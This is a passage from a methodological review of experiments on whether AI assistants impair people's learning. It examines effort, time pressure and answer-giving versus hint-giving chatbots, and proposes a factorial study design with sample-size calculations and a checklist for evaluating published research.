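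The reading test used new texts, so nobody could reuse an answer. But ten minutes with a chatbot or five practice questions could hardly change an adult's reading ability much. The control group may have learned how to handle the format, since every question asked how one text's author would respond to another text. If that doesn't explain the 13-point gap, the most likely reason is that the AI group tried less hard.

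### Giving up and not knowing how

More skipping can result from weaker learning as well as lower persistence. Someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions will probably skip a division problem sooner than someone who remembers, even if both are equally willing to work. Liu and colleagues are therefore only partly right to treat skipping as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability because wrong answers carried no penalty.

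Low effort doesn't always lead to a skip, either. A bored participant can type any fraction and move on, which counts as a wrong answer. In the reading experiment, the researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. This rule catches the fastest guesses but not someone who skims for 20 seconds.

Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so skips account for part of the AI group's deficit in each experiment. But the AI group also solved a smaller share of the problems it attempted: 71% against the controls' 83% in the first experiment, 79% against 83% in the second, and 83% against 90% in the reading experiment. People tend to skip the problems they find hardest, so the group that skips more is left with easier ones, and these figures may understate the difference in ability.

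Researchers could better separate effort from ability by including a problem that each participant had already solved unaided. Skipping it would be stronger evidence of unwillingness than skipping a new problem. They could also pay a random half of the participants for correct test answers. If the deficit were smaller in the paid half than in the unpaid half, lack of effort must have contributed to it.

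One explanation that Liu and colleagues offer is that people who have seen an assistant finish each task in seconds may expect tasks to be that quick, so ordinary work feels slow. Swaroop and colleagues saw a similar effect when people kept working faster after the timers were removed. If Liu and colleagues' explanation is right, the deficit should fade as people get used to working alone again, but three problems are too few to show this.

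### Hurrying without a deadline

In these experiments, the AI group did worse even though nobody had a deadline or was told to be fast. This suggests that a deficit doesn't require either kind of time pressure. In the second experiment, where exclusions were balanced across groups, the deficit was small but statistically significant (p = 0.019).

Yet participants still had a reason to hurry. Because the fee was flat, finishing the first experiment in 7 minutes instead of 13 would have raised a participant's pay from $12 an hour to about $22. Both groups had this incentive, but someone with the assistant could type "answer?" and submit the reply, finishing quickly with a perfect practice record. Controls could finish quickly only by guessing or skipping, which is harder to do in good conscience after being asked to do their best. The flat fee could therefore have reduced practice more in the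 AI group than in the control group. The paper does not report how long each group took, so readers cannot check whether the AI group rushed.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the controls' 77%. Taking answers may have lowered people's scores, or people who were weaker or in a hurry may have been more likely to take answers. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the assistant, solved 89%. They can't have learned fractions from an assistant they didn't use, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though all these groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems.

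Zhi and colleagues removed the reward for finishing early by keeping everyone for a fixed session, and their chatbot users still remembered less.

### Answers or hints in the same lesson

School pupils can't leave a lesson early to earn more elsewhere. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (published in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils practised and took a closed-book exam. Classes differed only in what pupils could use during practice. Some had a chatbot that gave answers, some had one designed to give hints, and some had only their books and notes.

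| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Answer-giving chatbot | +13.7 points (48% higher) | −5.4 points (17% lower) |
| Hint-giving chatbot | +36.1 points (127% higher) | −0.4 points (no detectable difference) |

The 5.4-point deficit comes from a model that adjusts for earlier grades, teachers and graders. The simple comparison that Bastani and colleagues registered in advance gives a deficit of 3.5 points, or about 11%.

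Each exam problem resembled a practice problem without repeating it. In one practice session, older pupils had to find a line parallel to a given line, and in the exam they had to find a line perpendicular to a different one. Copying the practice answer did not help with the exam problem, so this test measures skill better than the fraction tests did.

All pupils had the same amount of class time, so the trial comes close to isolating the effect of the type of help. Pupils with the answer-giving chatbot averaged 15.5 minutes between their first and last messages, and pupils with the hint-giving one averaged about two minutes more. That difference seems too short to explain the gap in exam results. The researchers have no comparable record for the classes without a chatbot, and they don't know what pupils did once they had their answers.

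The chatbots also differed in accuracy. The hint-giving one had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes in its instructions. The other had neither, and when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Its users may have done worse because its errors misled them. Bastani and colleagues think copying was the main cause, because the chatbot's errors in reasoning lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. But for problems that the chatbot never got wrong, their model estimates a deficit of only 3.5 points (95% confidence interval from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 1.8), so errors could explain some of the harm.

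Lack of effort is a less likely explanation here than in the fraction experiments, because the exam counted towards pupils' grades. Pupils who had used the answer-giving chatbot also reported spending about as long on the exam as the others, so there is no sign that they gave up early. But the practice also counted towards grades, which gave them a good reason to copy the chatbot's answers.

All the classes had equally long sessions, so lesson length alone can't explain why the chatbot that gave answers did harm and the one that gave hints did not. It could still have affected the size of the deficit. Pupils with only books scored 28% on the practice problems, and some may have run out of time. With longer lessons they might have learned more, and the answer-giving chatbot would have looked worse by comparison. But pupils with that chatbot might equally have used the extra time to study its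 answers.

### A surprise test after 45 days

All these tests came within minutes of the practice, but Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited 45 days. In late 2024 he gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except AI tools. He then invited them to a session without saying what it was for, and gave them a timed test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Of the 85 students who came, those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right and the others got 68.5% (d = 0.68).

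The ChatGPT users reported spending 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. Two weeks is plenty of time for a ten-minute talk, so a tight deadline is unlikely to explain the shorter preparation. More probably, the assistant made the work quicker and students stopped when the talk was ready. Time on task would then be a mediator, and part of the deficit could come from shorter study time even if no one felt hurried.

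Barcaui tried to remove the effect of time by adjusting for hours of preparation, which reduced the gap from 11 percentage points to 6.5. He concludes that ChatGPT does harm beyond shortening study time. But the adjustment compares the groups at about 4.5 hours of preparation, which few students in either group were near. If the hours follow a bell curve with the spread he reports, about 10% of the ChatGPT users prepared for at least that long, and about 14% of the others for that long or less. As with the Chinese homework data, the ChatGPT users in this comparison may be unusually diligent, which could hide part of the deficit. Errors in students' memory of their hours would probably exaggerate it, because the adjustment would then remove too little of the effect of time.

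The paper's figures on study time are also inconsistent. The averages and spreads it reports imply a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 11, but it gives 4.92. The 6.5 points are not a reliable estimate of the gap that remains when study time is equal.

Other features of the study also make the main result less certain. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all the topics equally. A student's preparation should therefore have helped with only some of the questions, which makes the 11-point gap surprisingly large. No one checked whether the students without ChatGPT had avoided AI, and about 62% of them used such tools often. Any secret AI use in that group would have made the deficit look smaller.

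Barcaui also argues that the ChatGPT users forgot faster. His chart shows both groups falling from 100% on the first day, with a steeper fall for ChatGPT users, but he did not test anyone on the first day. They may have known less from the beginning and forgotten at the same rate. An early test would have made it possible to calculate:

extra forgetting = deficit after 45 days − deficit on the first day

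If both deficits were 11 points, the assistant would have weakened learning without speeding up forgetting. If the first deficit were zero, an immediate test would not have detected the harm.

Some evidence from other studies suggests that early results can last. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a chess training experiment in which people who could ask for AI help whenever they liked still did worse than others weeks after the training ended. The gain among Contractor and Reyes's students was as large after a week as on the first day.

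## A complete design that could separate the explanations

To separate the explanations, an experiment has to vary the assistant, the time and the goal independently. Zhi and colleagues came closest by varying access and time, but all their participants had the same goal. Nobody has run the design proposed below. It is for programmers learning the Trio library, because Shen and Tamkin have already piloted suitable tasks and tried five versions of a quiz.

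### The protocol

Researchers randomly assign each person to work with or without an assistant, under a tight or ample time limit, and with an instruction to finish fast or to learn, which makes eight groups. Two additional comparison groups get ample time and the speed instruction, which is close to what the developers had. One gets finished solutions but no assistant, and the other has the assistant but must attempt each task before using it.

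1. Set the limits from an untimed pilot. For the two Trio tasks, 30 and 60 minutes would be a reasonable first guess, since the developers' control group averaged about 25 minutes while hurrying.
2. Give everyone a 15-minute pretest on Python and asynchronous programming, and check that they can use a chatbot. Exclude unsuitable people now, before anyone has a group, so that exclusions can't unbalance the groups.
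3. Sort people by pretest score and assign them at random within each band of scores.
4. Show people with the tight limit an unrelated 30-minute film before they start. All sessions then last equally long, and the test follows straight after practice under both limits.
5. Pay everyone the same flat fee and let nobody leave early. People who finish the tasks may keep studying them or read a magazine.
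6. Give everyone a side panel with Trio's documentation, which also contains the chatbot for people who have one. Remove the panel before the test, so that every screen changes in a similar way.
7. Ask everyone, before the test, whether they had enough time.
8. Give everyone a 25-minute test without AI, using new problems on half of the library's concepts. Test the other half at least a week later. Chance decides which half comes first, and no concept appears in both tests, so the first test gives little practice for the second.
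9. Record screens during the practice and both tests.

The chatbot should be able to solve both tasks, and its version should stay the same throughout. Otherwise a deficit could come from wrong answers, as it may have in the Turkish mathematics trial. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes two experiments with similar precautions. The researchers screened participants for prompting skill and controlled the assistant so that differences in its accuracy wouldn't distort the results.

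The group given finished solutions helps show whether the answers alone cause the deficit or the conversation matters too. Each person in this group sees the solutions for as long as an earlier chatbot user with a similar pretest score kept the tasks open, then gets the magazine. If this group and the chatbot group score equally badly, having the answers is probably enough to cause the deficit. If the group with solutions does better, writing requests may have distracted the chatbot users from the code.

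For the group that must attempt each task first, the chatbot stays locked until participants have run some code of their own or tried for five minutes. Wu and colleagues suggest interfaces that encourage a first attempt or delay help. Zhi and colleagues cite a study of mathematics learning in which AI explanations helped most when students had first tried the problems themselves. In their own experiment, people who got the chatbot only for the final third of the session included 1.80 more of their own arguments in their essays when they had 30 minutes instead of 10. This gain was nearly as large as the gain among people who never had the chatbot. Because the group with late access still had help while writing, the effect on later unassisted work still needs testing.

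### What each explanation predicts

The deficits below are invented and are in standard deviations. The largest in each row equals the developers' 0.74. The last two columns give the interactions. The first is the average deficit under the tight limit minus the average under the ample one, and the second is the average deficit under the speed instruction minus the average under the learning one.

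| Explanation | Fast, tight | Fast, ample | Learn, tight | Learn, ample | Tight − ample | Fast − learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry causes the deficit | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| The assistant does the thinking | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Only unaided learners use extra time well | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.74 | −0.37 | 0 |
| People aren't trying to learn | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |

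In the first row, a tight limit and a speed instruction each hurry people and each account for half of the gap, so the gap disappears only when neither applies. In the last row, a learning instruction removes the gap even under a tight limit. The group told to learn under a tight limit is therefore the most informative for telling these two explanations apart.

The recall scores in Zhi and colleagues' study look most like the third row, but the estimate of how much the gap in scores grew is too uncertain to be conclusive.

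More than one explanation may be true, and test scores can't distinguish some mixtures of them. Adding the first and third rows gives deficits of 1.11, 1.11, 0.74 and 0.74, and so does adding the second row to half of the fourth. Hurry matters a great deal in the first mixture, but its effect on the time comparison cancels out because unaided learners also benefit from extra time. The recordings could offer some evidence, for example if chatbot users under the tight limit skipped explanations that others read.

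Participants' answers about whether they had enough time also matter, because if people with 30 minutes felt no more rushed than people with 60, equal deficits under the two limits would provide little evidence about the effect of hurry.

### How many people the design needs

Sample sizes here assume an 80% chance of detecting a true effect (80% power) and a two-sided 5% significance level. These choices put the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 into the formula. For a simple difference of d standard deviations between two groups:

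people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

An interaction combines four group averages instead of two, each with its own random error, so the number doubles. For an interaction of size I:

people per cell = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / I² ≈ 31.4 / I²

A pretest reduces both numbers because it explains some of the variation in test scores. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, show that if the pretest correlates with the final test at r, researchers can multiply the sample size by 1 − r². They also recommend adding one person per group, which matters mainly in small studies.

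| What the study should detect | Size | People per group or cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple difference | 0.50 | 63 | 126 |
| Interaction | 0.50 | 126 | 504 |
| Interaction of half the developers' effect | 0.37 | 229 | 916 |
| The same, with a pretest (r = 0.6) | 0.37 | 147 | 588 |

The more strongly the pretest correlates with the final test, the fewer people the study needs. Nobody in the study should know Trio yet, so the pretest can cover only related knowledge, which may weaken the correlation. With r = 0.4, each cell would need 193 people instead of 147. Borm and colleagues' formula also assumes that researchers adjust for the pretest statistically. If they subtracted it from the final score instead, a correlation of 0.6 would reduce the sample by only 20%, compared with 36%. Researchers should choose the adjustment before they see the results.

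The pretest would also reveal chance differences between the groups. In the study of developers, six of the 26 people in the control group got full marks on a five-question check of asynchronous programming, compared with three of the 26 in the AI group.

A study with the eight main groups needs hardly more people than one with only four, because researchers can average over the two instructions when they estimate how the time limit changes the deficit. Each of the four cells in that comparison then contains two groups. With 74 people per group, the total is 592. Researchers can use the same data to estimate how the instruction changes the deficit.

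Adding 74 people for each comparison group brings the total to 740. That is enough to detect a difference of 0.37 between either comparison group and the chatbot users who worked under the same conditions. If one person in five misses the later test, the researchers need to recruit about 925.

They would still have too few people to learn whether the time limit matters more under one instruction than under the other. Detecting a difference of 0.37 there would take about 294 people in each of the eight groups, or 2,352 in all. The statistics blog Data Colada similarly warns that if a simple study needs 100 people, testing whether a second factor removes the effect takes 400, and testing whether a third factor removes that change takes 1,600.

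Testing whether time pressure causes the whole deficit takes far fewer people than testing whether it causes half. Detecting the developers' deficit of 0.74 takes about 29 people in each of two groups. Detecting the effect of ample time on that deficit would take 58 people in each of four cells if ample time removed the deficit completely, and 229 per cell if it only halved it. The larger study would need about sixteen times as many people in total as the two-group study. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, a 2023 post, explains this ratio. For a given total number of people, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of a simple difference, so detecting an interaction half as large as that difference takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

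Small studies that detect an interaction tend to overestimate its size. Suppose Shen and Tamkin had divided their 52 developers among four cells and the true interaction was 0.37. They would have had about a 10% chance of detecting it, and only estimates of about 1.1 or more, roughly three times the true value, would have been statistically significant. Such low power is common. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports that the median power to detect a typical interaction was 18% across 159 studies.

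Planning a study from an earlier result is also risky, because the true effect may be smaller than expected. Shen and Tamkin assumed a deficit of 0.85, half of what their last pilot had found. If the true deficit is 0.5, their study had only about a 44% chance of detecting it.

An interaction estimate near zero would also be informative in the full design. Each estimate's 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.26 in either direction, so an estimate of zero would make it unlikely that time pressure accounts for half of a deficit as large as the developers'.

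### A cheaper version with four groups

Dropping the instruction from the design would barely reduce the number of participants, because the four remaining groups would need 147 people each, or 588 in all. A smaller study has to look for a larger effect. It could compare people with and without the assistant under two combinations of conditions: a tight time limit with the speed instruction, and an ample time limit with the learning instruction. With the same pretest, 81 people in each of the four groups, or 324 in all, are enough to detect an interaction of 0.5.

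Combining the conditions makes the contrast as large as possible, but researchers couldn't tell which condition mattered. Under both the first and the last explanation in the table of predictions, the deficit would fall from 0.74 to zero. If it did, researchers could then pay for the full design to find the cause. If the deficit stayed the same, hurry and lack of interest in learning would probably not be the main causes, although opposite effects could still cancel out.

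A laboratory that can run only two groups should give both ample time and the learning instruction. With the pretest, 41 people per group are enough to detect a deficit of 0.5. This study could show that a deficit arises without time pressure, but not how much time pressure would add to it.

### When employers can't assign deadlines

An employer can't randomize many of the deadlines in an accounts office, because customers and tax offices set them, but it can randomize when people get the assistant and when they lose it. Wang and Baiocchi propose doing this with a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some people have the assistant throughout, some never have it, some start using it at staggered dates, and others lose it at staggered dates. In each period, researchers compare people who have just lost the assistant with people who haven't had it yet.

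In the Polish colonoscopy study, the number of procedures rose just as AI arrived. If AI had arrived at different times for different doctors, some would have worked through the same busy months without it, and researchers could have compared the two groups. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the tool.

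Researchers can study time pressure in such a trial by recording deadlines that the assistant can't affect, such as the end of the month in the accounts office, and comparing deficits in busy and quiet weeks. But busy weeks may also bring different work, so it is better to give randomly chosen people protected time, such as half an hour after each assisted job to go through the solution. The manager may be unable to move the trainee's noon deadline but could give her half an hour after lunch. If protected time reduced the deficit, more time to study would be part of the remedy, though some of the effect could come from people seeing that their employer wants them to learn.

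Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that future changes don't affect what people do now, and that one person's assistant doesn't affect anyone else's work. Both assumptions can fail in an office. People who know they will lose the assistant in March may start practising in February, and a colleague without the assistant can ask someone who has it. Researchers could assign access by team, and tell people that their access will change without saying when. Assigning access by team requires more participants, because colleagues tend to resemble one another.

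The staggered dates also reduce precision, since only a few people lose the assistant at any one time. In Wang and Baiocchi's illustration, 20 people follow ten different schedules over five periods. Their method is for tools that give a single recommendation and don't change during the trial. They note that many language models don't fit this description, although the same ideas apply.

Before starting, an employer should check that the assistant helps with the work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* mentions a randomized trial in which AI of the kind used in the Polish study didn't improve detection. If a tool doesn't help, people may never come to rely on it, and finding no skill loss would be weak evidence about more useful tools.

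Effects in ordinary use may be small. For a study of students who use AI in their normal coursework, Fan recommends planning for a difference of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The formula for a simple difference gives between 392 and 1,568 people per group, even before allowing for students who share a class. Fan also wants meaningful consent, no penalty for opting out, and records that the people who assign grades don't control. In a workplace, the equivalent would be keeping individual results from managers.

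### Cost, realism and natural use

The two sessions of the full protocol would take about two and a quarter hours. Paying 925 people would cost about $250,000 at $120 an hour, the rate implied by the developers' fee and the maximum length of their session, or about $59,000 at roughly $64 per person, the amount Contractor and Reyes paid each student. The version with four groups needs about 405 recruits if a fifth of them miss the later test, and paying them would cost about $109,000 at the hourly rate or $26,000 at the student payment.

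The protocol differs from ordinary work in several ways. In particular, nobody can leave early, so the results may understate skill loss in an office. A laboratory with enough funding could add two groups, one with the assistant and one without, whose members may leave with full pay as soon as they finish.

Some people given the chatbot may also choose not to use it. If only 70% use it and the deficit among them is 0.5, the average deficit falls to 0.35, and the study needs about twice as many people to detect it. Encouraging everyone to use the chatbot would help, but it would make the study less natural and might lead people to hand over more of the thinking. Screen recording could lead them to hand over less, if people work more carefully when they know someone will watch.

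The choice of assistant matters too. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that carry out coding tasks by themselves to harm learning more than their chatbot did, because the user has less to do. They also note that skills usually take months or years to form, and that their participants had less reason to learn Trio than people who need it for their jobs. Longer studies inside companies could address both problems, but researchers would have less control over how much time participants have.

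Other researchers have concentrated on the kind of help people get. Fan proposes randomly assigning both novices and experts to receive answers, hints, feedback on their own attempt, or an evaluation of it. This experiment would show more about how to design an assistant than the protocol above, but less about time pressure. It could also test the "learning modes" that AI companies already offer. As of mid-2026, Fan had found no published study of whether people learn more with them.

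*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment that compared people working without AI to people who had an assistant, either alone or with feedback on how they were using it, a reward, or both. The feedback led people to hand over less of their thinking. Adding this feedback to the protocol would show whether it also protects people who are in a hurry.

### A checklist for judging a published study

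The name of an effect can suggest a result before anyone has measured it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies improvement. "Deskilling" implies a loss of skill, so a reader should first check what the researchers measured.

Some of the warning signs below are more serious than others. Uneven exclusions and secret AI use can create a false deficit or hide a real one. A speed instruction given to both groups doesn't invalidate a finding of a deficit, but it limits the finding to people who work under similar instructions.

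| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Did participants already have the skill? | The paper reports lost skill but has no test from before people used AI. |
| Did chance decide who got the assistant? | People chose for themselves, or the researchers excluded many more people from one group. |
| Did the control group work without AI? | The only evidence is a promise or a survey answer. |
| How many people in each group ran out of time? | The paper gives the time limit but not these numbers. |
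| What did the researchers ask people to do? | They asked for speed, or gave the two groups different advice. |
| Did finishing early pay? | People earned a flat fee and could leave when they were done. |
| Did people feel rushed? | The researchers infer it from the limit and never asked. |
| Does the main result adjust for time on task? | The paper treats the adjusted figure as the effect of AI at equal time. |
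| Did people use the assistant, and was it right? | The paper has no logs and no check of the answers. |
| Did the test measure the skill? | It repeats practice problems, or nearly everyone scores very high or very low. |
| When was the test? | It came minutes after the assistant disappeared, but the paper draws conclusions about lasting skill. |
| Does time pressure change the deficit? | One gap is significant and the other isn't, but nobody tested the difference between them. |
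| Was the study large enough? | It had far fewer than 63 people per group for a moderate deficit, or 126 per cell for an interaction of the same size. |
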